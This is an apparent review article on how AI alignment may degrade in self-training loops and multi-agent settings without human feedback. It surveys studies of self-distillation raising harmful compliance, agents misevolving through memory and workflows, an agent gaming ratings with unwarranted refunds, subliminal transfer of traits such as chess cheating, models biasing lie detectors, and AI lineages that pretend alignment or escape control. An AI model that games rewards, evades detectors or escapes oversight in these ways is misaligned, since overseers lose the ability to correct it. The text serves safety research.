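The data-processing inequality allows a system to keep all its information about human standards, for example by storing an unaltered copy of its original parameters. The inequality also doesn't determine how a model behaves. A model can behave better without new information if it learns to apply what it already knows, as when Constitutional AI has a model rewrite its answers according to principles. It can also behave worse while retaining a perfect record of what people want.

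The only reason to expect a decline is the coverage argument, which is based on the rounds in which a safe behaviour is missing from the data. But a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 appears at least once in 63% of samples of 10,000, and in those samples it appears 1.6 times on average, compared with an average of one across all samples. If each model copies its data exactly, these increases offset the losses in the other samples, and the behaviour's average probability across runs doesn't change, although in most individual runs it eventually disappears.

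The same random process applies to harmful behaviours. If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time and the loop only copies samples, about 5% of runs will end with only harmful answers and 95% with none. The average rate of harmful answers across runs stays at 5%. It rises only if something favours harmful outputs over safe ones, such as a reward for finishing tasks regardless of how the agent does so. Real loops may well contain such a pressure, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

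The coverage argument also assumes that the system updates only on fresh synthetic data. A closed loop receives no new human information, but it can keep its original human examples in every training set. The behaviours in those examples are then never missing, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The regression results suggest that error would level off in this case.

Written principles could survive word for word in the same way, but their effect might still change, because each new model has to interpret them and may do so differently. Old examples and principles also give little guidance on situations their writers had not imagined. A loop that keeps its human material should therefore do best on familiar problems and worst on those that its new abilities make possible.

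The trilemma may still hold in a strict sense, because error in the accumulation model rises by up to 64% before it settles, so safety does change. But a limited rise is very different from the "irreversible degradation" the researchers describe. Their formal conclusion is also more cautious than their claim of impossibility, because it describes only what typically happens if training reaches a stage where some safe behaviours have become too rare to appear reliably in a sample.

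Two of their proposed remedies support the same point because they need no new information from people: regularly comparing the agents with the original base model, and going back to an earlier checkpoint if the difference becomes too large. If such checks work, an isolated system can limit its own drift, though going back discards some of what it has learned.

### Two closed experiments

The researchers also ran two self-evolving systems for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one, a questioner agent wrote problems for a solver agent, and reinforcement learning updated both. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory.

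They tested each round's agents with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for text that defeats a model's refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether the attacks succeeded. They also tested the agents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs.

In the reinforcement-learning system, attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on, and the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. In the memory system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness declined faster, perhaps because the summaries repeated and reinforced mistakes.

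This is degradation as defined here, and it is more direct evidence than the proof. The cause is less certain because the researchers didn't run the same systems with human safety examples mixed in, or with an equal amount of training on human-written problems. Training a model on almost any narrow task can weaken its earlier safety training, so the decline may reflect what the agents practised rather than who supplied the data. The starting score of 3.6 also suggests that the attacks were already effective before the loop began.

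Neither system closely matches the process in the proof, where each model learns to imitate a sample of its predecessor's outputs. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs over others, and a shared memory changes what the agents read. Twenty rounds are also too few to tell whether the decline would continue or level off, as it does in the earlier error model when a is below 1.

### Was Moltbook isolated?

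The researchers looked for evidence outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. They treated it as a closed community and picked out worrying conversations. Agents joined "Crustafarianism", a religion based on crustaceans, and wrote doctrine for it. Agents also praised a post called "Wake the Machine", which urged AI systems to break free of human control, and some added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. One agent proposed a compressed symbolic language, and others offered to extend it.

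People had considerable access to this supposedly closed community. The security company Wiz found a database error that gave outsiders control of the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that a person could post as an agent with a simple web request. For a time, anybody could also edit existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one.

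In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which agents were acting on their own. Moltbook agents normally ran on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li looked for regular gaps between posts. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person had probably prompted them. The rest were unclear.

This makes several of the trilemma paper's examples look doubtful. The first agent to post about Crustafarianism had an irregular pattern. A security shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, and afterwards anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total. WinWard, the account behind "Wake the Machine", was one of four accounts that produced about a third of all comments, nearly all on one day. Li attributes those four accounts to a coordinated bot farm.

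Post timing is an imperfect way to tell human-operated agents from autonomous ones, since an agent may post irregularly for technical reasons. Li also gives conflicting accounts of which kind came back first after the shutdown, which weakens his main check on the method. His percentages are best read as rough estimates. But the claim that Moltbook was isolated from human input is wrong whatever the percentages are, because people configured the agents, prompted them and could write their posts.

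Agents read and answered one another's posts, but nothing in the examples indicates that anyone trained new models on the conversations, so the examples don't show self-evolution through retraining either. The agents also had few of the long interactions that are supposed to weaken safety. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked at all of Moltbook instead of selected conversations. The average content soon stabilised, while individual posts remained varied and didn't converge on a narrow set of topics. This counts against the claim that the site was collapsing into an echo chamber. But people kept feeding new material into it, so its continued variety is no better evidence about closed loops than the manifestos were.

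## Experiments with models and agents that retrain themselves

The two closed experiments on Qwen3-8B ended with less safe agents, but they had no comparison that could identify the cause. The cause is easier to isolate in a simpler loop, where a single model repeatedly learns from itself. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that a model that initially refuses harmful requests can end up complying with almost all of them after training only on its own answers.

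### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus extra text, such as a hint or a correction, while the student receives only the request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) towards the teacher's. If the extra text is "check your arithmetic", the developer hopes the model will later check its arithmetic without the reminder. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

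There are two variants, which differ in who writes the answers. In off-policy training, the teacher writes an answer with the extra text in view, and the student learns to find that answer likely without it. In on-policy training, the student writes the answer, and the teacher only supplies its own probabilities for each token. At each token, training reduces

off-policy: KL(teacher ‖ student), on the teacher's answers

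on-policy: KL(student ‖ teacher), on the student's answers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two open models with about 14 billion parameters each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Before training, both models refused or safely answered all 20. The extra text was a short, fixed cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Before training, adding either cue to the prompt did not make the models comply with harmful requests more often. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

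The team then tested the models on two sets of unseen requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, and an AI judge decides whether the model complied with each one. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is.

With "Excellent" and off-policy training, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. "I like Owls" brought Phi-4 to 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the rise in compliance.

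The team also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model instructed to accept refusals. In the on-policy runs the user praised each answer, and in the off-policy runs it said beforehand how it liked explanations to be presented. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy. But these users were not entirely neutral. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the on-policy user had to be positive about everything, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too. In the off-policy runs, a stated preference for clear and useful explanations may have made the model more likely to give one.

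### Harmless prompts and larger models

In early trials, training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The team then searched for harmless prompts that, when used for training, would move the model's answers closer to those of an already misaligned model. Training on these prompts raised compliance with harmful requests. The team also mixed harmful requests with random harmless prompts, such as "How many days are in a leap year?" The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

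| Training prompts | Variant | Phi-4 14B (26% at start) | Qwen3 14B (31% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, half random harmless | Off-policy | 94% | 84% |
| Half harmful, half random harmless | On-policy | 98% | 48% |
| A quarter harmful, the rest random harmless | Off-policy | 90% | 72% |
| A quarter harmful, the rest random harmless | On-policy | 75% | 14% |
| Selected harmless only | Off-policy | 70% | 83% |
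| Selected harmless only | On-policy | 70% | 53% |

The training settings varied between runs, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the mixture. Still, adding harmless prompts wasn't reliable protection. The last two rows show that developers can't certify a training set as safe just by reading it. But the search used a misaligned model as its target, so those rows are weak evidence of how often a developer would choose such prompts by accident.

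Larger models changed more. Among six Qwen3 models trained off-policy with "Excellent", the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) became slightly safer, while the largest (32 billion) became less safe, with compliance rising 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Small models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse, but that can't explain why the smallest improved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to extra text in the prompt, which gives self-distillation more to amplify.

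### How a small shift can grow

In their explanation, the cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities, the student absorbs the change, and the next teacher adds another change to it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening its answer in a compliant way, the cue always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of such an opening, and the student fully matches the teacher in each round.

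| Round | Teacher keeps changing | Teacher stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 95% | 1.6% |

A student trained on a frozen teacher catches up after one round and has nothing more to learn. If the teacher keeps changing, each round applies the same small nudge again, much as self-rewarding training can turn a slight preference into near certainty.

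When the team froze the teacher at the starting model, compliance did not rise. Ordinary training on the starting teacher's 20 safe answers lowered it slightly. The rise in compliance therefore seems to require recursion, at least with this cue and these prompts.

The measured difference between the updated model and the original was concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. This fits earlier research suggesting that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model that usually refuses in its first sentence may have little else to stop it from complying with a harmful request once that sentence changes.

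The explanation is incomplete, because the cues didn't increase compliance in the starting models. The initial shift must have been too small to change many answers, or the models' response to the cue must have changed during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and don't know which properties make a cue dangerous. With enough further training, the models broke down altogether, for example by repeating the cue. The team left out any model whose answers were nonsensical more than 5% of the time.

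### Was the lack of people the cause?

The headline figures come from the worst point in training. For each setting, the team scored the model on separate validation questions after successive passes through the training prompts, and reported the version with the highest combined misalignment score. This is a reasonable way to find out how bad the problem can get, but it overstates the misalignment a developer would see after stopping at an arbitrary point. Still, the worst point in the off-policy runs with "Excellent" came after only four to six passes through the 20 requests, or 80 to 120 updates.

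Compliance with harmful requests is also a narrow measure of alignment error. When Qwen3 trained on-policy on selected harmless prompts, its SORRY-Bench compliance rose from 31% to 53%, but its StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly. Some of the extra compliance may therefore have done little harm, though Qwen3 14B judged the StrongREJECT answers, including those from models trained from it. Neither benchmark tests whether a model deceives people or resists correction, so "misalignment" in the paper's title covers less than it does in most discussions of advanced AI.

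None of the runs reintroduced human feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it would have helped. The runs with a frozen teacher and those with the control cue stayed safe without it, so the absence of human feedback was not enough on its own to cause the decline. The experiment does show that alignment can degrade in a loop without people, even when nothing in the starting data looks harmful.

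Stopping this decline might not have required people either. A developer could use the same validation questions to pick the safest version instead of the least safe, or to halt training when compliance starts to rise. These checks would work only for failures someone has thought to test for.

### Agents that learn from experience

AI agents can also change without any update to their parameters, by keeping notes, writing tools and reorganising the steps they follow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such self-improvement makes agents less safe. They looked for unwanted changes, which they call misevolution, in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

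To test the effect of memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent didn't refuse but the attack still failed. To find out whether the agent's own experience caused the change, researchers would need to also test it with equally long coding advice written by people.

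In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The simulated customer gave feedback throughout, and that feedback caused the problem. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because customer satisfaction is only one part of what the business and its customers would endorse on reflection. The researchers tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate.

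They also gave seven leading models invented records of past successes that pointed towards a bad decision. One medical agent with such a record offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone with a gunshot wound. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the misleading record in more than 60% of cases, and never made these mistakes without it. This shows that a misleading memory is dangerous, but not how often agents would build up such memories on their own, because the researchers wrote the records themselves.

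In tests of the model route, systems invented their own coding problems, solved them and trained on the results. All of them became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two tracked over 200 training steps. A computer-using agent that chose its own training tasks stopped refusing harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing sites it had avoided before. But as with the Qwen3-8B agents, the cause may be training on a narrow set of tasks, regardless of who chose them.

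The workflow test began with an agent that answered coding questions in one step. An automatic search tried 20 revisions and kept the one that scored best on coding problems. The winner made a seemingly harmless change, writing three solutions and combining them. The combining step favoured the most detailed solution even if the request was malicious, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The search scored only coding performance, so losing refusals did not lower a revision's score.

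The researchers tried simple remedies. They told the agent to treat the notes in its memory as references and make its own decision, and they gave the workflow's combining step an instruction to pay attention to safety.

| Route | Refusals before | After self-improvement | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

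For one self-trained model, extra safety training raised the rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training. These were quick first attempts, so better remedies may well recover more of the lost safety.

In the tool tests, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average when they created a tool for one task and reused it for a riskier one. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best agent refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69% when told to check for safety first.

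*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, counts a safety failure as evolutionary only if its effects persist into later versions or influence later updates. An unsafe tool that an agent saves and reuses meets that condition, but a failure to notice malicious code on first reading does not, because the agent may have missed such code just as often before it began to improve itself. The tool results are therefore weaker evidence of degradation than the memory and workflow results, which compare an agent's behavior with its own earlier behavior.

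### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's flaws may grow over many rounds of training. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering the data one generation produces for the next may not be enough to remove them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example from Cloud's team, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning. Misaligned teachers can pass on misalignment in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

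Cloud's team explained the effect by the shared origin of teacher and student. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and J describes how a model's outputs on the training data change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by about ηJᵀJδ. How far this step points in the teacher's direction depends on

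δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the data are about, a small step towards the teacher's outputs never points away from the teacher's parameters, and the student may pick up other traits along the way. The argument doesn't apply to models with different origins, because the difference between their parameters isn't small. Even for models with a shared origin it covers only a single step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes.

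Cloud's team found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later experiments suggest that a shared origin makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that were more or less closely related to them. The table shows how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every comparable student without a biased teacher, and the median gain in those cases.

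| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These were small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap at a larger scale. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

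*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to the way models represent traits. Researchers can often make a model show a trait by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. A student that learns this pattern because it helps predict the teacher's numbers also acquires the trait. Parts of the pattern are specific to one model, so they help less when the student is a different model.

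A student built from a different model than its teacher may lose its protection against picking up the teacher's preferences when it learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy runs, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students built from the same model as their teacher did not consistently pick it up more readily. Companies increasingly train models this way, so switching to an unrelated teacher is not a dependable safeguard.

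### How robust is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in open models but found it fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their tests, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without any, compared with 8.9% before training.

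Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a small model without LoRA, so calling the effect an "artifact" is too strong. But transfer still depends on prompts and settings, so not every hidden trait will necessarily survive in every successor. Researchers also deliberately gave the teachers their traits in these studies, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently.

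Teachers can also pass on more worrying traits than a love of owls. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, then trained students only on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names, although it had seen neither names nor French in training.

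Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested misaligned teachers that gave harmful advice or harmful critiques. On average, the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the model that both the teachers and students started from. The researchers removed misaligned answers before training students on the teachers' text. In the on-policy runs, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens.

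| What the student learned from | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The percentages are the students' misalignment rates. Filtering the students' own answers made no difference in a separate on-policy test with Qwen3 14B. Mathematics problems transmitted much less misalignment, even though the students saw more than six times as many examples. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of inheritance through their choice of prompts, but they can't count on eliminating it.

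In every case the student was less misaligned than its teacher, whereas in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' loop the error grew even though the first teacher wasn't misaligned. If each generation started from the same clean model and passed on 86% of its misalignment, the highest ratio in the table, about half of the original misalignment would remain after four or five generations. But a company may train the next model directly from the previous one's parameters, which can pass on flaws without subliminal learning. Gong and colleagues add that similar failures in several generations don't prove transmission, since all of them may have learned the flaw from a common source.

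### Self-training that preserves or restores safety

Self-distillation can also make a model safer if the extra text contains instructions to behave more safely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to earlier work in which Anthropic trained a model to behave as if a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless were always present. Meta used a similar step for Llama 2. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to refusals in several languages, and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to safety training that weakens reasoning less. *SHARD* (2026) is intended to produce answers that are both safe and helpful.

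When a developer writes safety instructions for the teacher, self-distillation spreads a human judgement that the developer supplied once, whereas "Excellent" contains no such judgement. Results are less promising when the extra text comes from ordinary users. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a study in which self-distillation from user conversations did little to improve alignment, and they leave open whether the method is more likely to worsen alignment than to improve it.

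Askin and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, using an aligned teacher to train misaligned students on the same varied prompts, none of which were specifically about safety. All three methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level. Misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment, so the models were easier to realign than to misalign. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this.

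The repair needed no new human labels, but it depended on a teacher that was still aligned, and much of that alignment presumably came from earlier human feedback. Like the frozen teacher in the self-distillation experiment, this teacher gave the student a fixed target. A developer who keeps an unaltered copy of an aligned model may therefore be able to use it to realign later versions, at least in situations the older model handles well.

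## Theories of drift and selection after human control ends

An unaltered copy of an aligned model can help realign later versions only if someone can tell that those versions have changed. In most experiments so far, training was short and ordinary tests revealed the change. Researchers have used theory to study what might happen over thousands of modifications to systems that may be able to hide what has gone wrong.

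### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, considers the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting the versions that look aligned on fixed and unreliable tests. A modification can be a round of training or just a new entry in an agent's long-term memory.

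In one thought experiment, an agent remembers months of work, and its attitudes shift as its memory grows. At first the developers notice and correct the changes, but later they need lie detectors to find them. They correct agents that set off the detectors and leave the others alone, so misalignment that the detectors miss becomes more common.

The argument for the hypothesis borrows from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room cools because heat can be spread out in far more ways than it can be concentrated, so random motion almost always spreads it out. Alignment similarly depends on a specific arrangement of a system's parameters and memories, so random changes should usually make an aligned system less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm until the fuel runs out. Clymer and colleagues suggest that selecting for alignment with a fixed test may also work only for a limited time, because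 systems eventually exploit the test's flaws, as in over-optimisation.

They also raise an objection to their own argument. Drifting systems would have to become misaligned while still passing every test. This hidden misalignment is a specific arrangement, just as alignment is, so random changes should lead out of it too. The analogy therefore works only if there is a reason why systems would move from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse.

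The counting argument offers one. Many different goals could lead a system to behave well during tests, but only a few of them are the goals its developers intended. Clymer and colleagues break this down into three claims about the space of all possible parameter settings:

- Settings that make a model covertly misaligned, yet as good at its training task as an aligned model, take up far more of the space than aligned settings.
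- Training can move a model from aligned settings to covertly misaligned ones without passing through settings that perform worse.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in a larger region than a smaller one, wherever it started.

If all three claims are true and the misaligned region is 999 times larger than the aligned one, a model that wanders for long enough will be aligned about 0.1% of the time. If worse-performing settings separate the regions, training will push the model back whenever it starts to cross, and the difference in size won't matter. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims. Even if all three are true, they describe only where a model eventually ends up, and getting there could take longer than anyone will train it.

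### Do current models drift?

Clymer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Arike and colleagues found that language-model agents' goals drift while the agents work, and Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data can remove a model's safety training. Cundy and colleagues found that lie detectors become less effective when models are trained against them, although it is unclear whether more training would make the detectors useless.

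DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is evidence against the hypothesis. It had no training to be honest or harmless, so the hypothesis predicts that it is much more likely than other models to be coherently misaligned, but its written reasoning looks mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues add that most misalignment they have seen resembles either a character from the training text or behaviour that training rewarded directly. They have not seen models acquire new goals by accident. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents, though it might describe more capable ones better.

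DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence that a model doesn't need alignment training to avoid obvious misalignment. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the drift hypothesis is about a system that starts out aligned and is then modified many times. A model that hid its goals well would also write benign-looking reasoning.

In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instruction-following data that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then gave it dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, a company asks for technical arguments against a law requiring off-switches for AI systems, and the model can give an honest assessment or a misleading one. Llama barely changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and the team considers the results inconclusive.

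Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation loop produced a far bigger change, but it did so by pushing repeatedly in one direction, not by random drift. A commenter on Clymer and colleagues' post makes a similar distinction, arguing that developers who reward a system for completing tasks and get one that neglects everything else have trained it towards the wrong goal. The commenter expects truly random damage to make current models behave more like the text predictors they started as, perhaps incoherently but without hidden goals.

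### Removing the fast drifters

Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start, to find out how quickly drift might happen. Each agent had its own probability of drifting into misalignment at each step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. The simulation replaced detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose traits it copied from the current population.

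The number of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the simulation kept removing the agents that drifted fastest. Most agents remaining after 10 steps took more than 10 steps to drift, and most remaining after 100 steps took more than 100.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this helps. In both populations, 2% of drifting agents are undetectable. In one, every aligned agent has a constant 10% chance of drifting at each step. In the other, the chance is 10% through step 10 and then falls as one divided by the number of steps so far.

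| Steps | Still aligned, constant drift | Still aligned, falling drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 82% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 89% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 85% |

When drift slows, the population loses only four or five percentage points each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The population does worse in the actual simulation because the undetectable trait spreads. Nothing removes the agents that have it, and replacements can copy it.

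Drift depends heavily on the initial population. If many agents start with a drift probability near zero, they soon make up most of the population and drift almost stops. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer such agents, drift still slowed, but only after much more misalignment had become permanent. The pace of drift therefore depends on how easily developers can find stable systems.

Alignment degrades by definition here, because undetectable agents never become aligned again. But an automatic detector can make the degradation very slow without any new human judgement, as long as the detector keeps working.

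### How training biases the detector

In a second toy model, training can damage the detector. Clymer and colleagues give a model four adjustable numbers: its capability, its alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's variance. The detector's reading is

min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

where noise is a random factor that averages 1. Training rewards capability and a high reading. It also occasionally nudges alignment down slightly, as an odd batch of training data might.

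During training, the detector increasingly overestimated alignment while true alignment fell. To find out why, the team removed parts of the model one at a time. The detector's bias still grew without the downward nudges, because a noisy detector sometimes flags a perfectly aligned model as misaligned, and training reduces these false alarms by raising the bias. Alignment still fell when the team kept the nudges but removed the noise.

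The formula explains the case without noise. Alignment and bias contribute equally to the reading, so training raises both whenever the reading drops. Suppose nudges reduce alignment from 100% to 98%. Training can restore the reading to 100% by raising alignment and bias by one point each, which leaves alignment at 99%. After 50 rounds of this, alignment is at 50% and the detector still reads 100%.

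Suppose developers install a new, unbiased detector after every ten corrections. Each new detector reveals the hidden loss, and training repairs half of it. Alignment then settles into a cycle between 80% and 90%, or between 90% and 95% if they replace the detector after every five corrections. Replacing the detector thus stops the continuing decline, and replacing it more often keeps alignment higher. As with renewed labels, the new information needn't come from people.

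A fixed detector could also keep working if fooling it makes the model worse at its work. For example, a lie detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs to write code. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a large enough penalty kept the model aligned. In the counting argument's terms, the penalty puts worse-performing settings between the two regions.

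The speed of drift in this model depends on how often training pushes the system towards misalignment, how noisy the detectors are, and how much capability the system loses by evading them. Nobody has measured these for a real system over long training. Longer memories and more training steps could speed up drift, and agents might deliberately spread misalignment to one another. But AI systems can also work on better detectors. Clymer and colleagues suggest that new tests could maintain alignment from outside, as the sun's energy keeps Earth warm. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or not a practical problem.

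### Selection after decoupling

Clymer and colleagues' simulation always removes the misaligned agents it detects. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider what happens when people can no longer do this. They use "decoupling" to mean the end of human control over which AI systems get deployed, funded and copied.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI systems with the same parameters or training recipe. Each instance either provides a service to people, which they call an aligned action, or puts all its resources into making more copies, which they call a self-directed action. Providing a service uses up some of the resources that could have gone into copying. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, whether or not the systems want to reproduce.

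While people are in control, they can restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed. If their judgements are always right, aligned lineages do best whenever the penalty is greater than the resources used for helping. But if people make mistakes, lineages can also do well by pretending to be aligned or by escaping through channels that people don't control. The table gives Lo and Zhao's example, in which helping takes 10% of resources, pretending takes 15%, escaping takes 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Each number is that type's growth relative to an unpenalized self-directed instance.

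| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Aligned instances grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties hurt them because people sometimes punish them by mistake, while pretenders and escapees avoid punishment. If people misjudged 30% of instances, no penalty would make aligned instances grow fastest, because the penalty would have to be above 23% for them to outgrow self-directed instances and below 19% for them to outgrow pretenders.

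Decoupling removes the penalties. If people then support aligned and self-directed systems equally, helping puts the aligned ones at a disadvantage because they get nothing extra in return. Suppose this disadvantage is 5% per six-month cycle of training and deployment, and 99% of instances are fully aligned when control ends. About 88% would still be aligned after 25 years, but only 37% after 50 years and 4% after 75. If the disadvantage were 20%, self-directed instances would be as numerous as aligned ones in about ten years.

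People can slow or prevent this through what Lo and Zhao call reciprocation, which means giving resources to AI systems or restoring them after a failure. Instances with the same parameters and infrastructure can all fail together. If people mostly restore systems that have been helpful, helping works like insurance, and a lineage that mixes both behaviours can outgrow one that only copies itself. When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

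p/k − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, k is the cost of helping, and s is the probability that people restore an aligned instance, while they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The last term, h, is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. With p at 2% and k at 10%, the formula gives:

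| People's accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 95% | none | 15% |
| 90% | none | 8% |
| 85% | none | none |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.4% |

Even perfectly targeted restoration preserves only a fifth of aligned behaviour here, because failures are too rare for restoration to fully offset the resources that instances lose by helping. Regular rewards can preserve all of the aligned behaviour. If people reward aligned instances 90% of the time and self-directed ones 10% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal resources makes up for the 10% it loses by helping.

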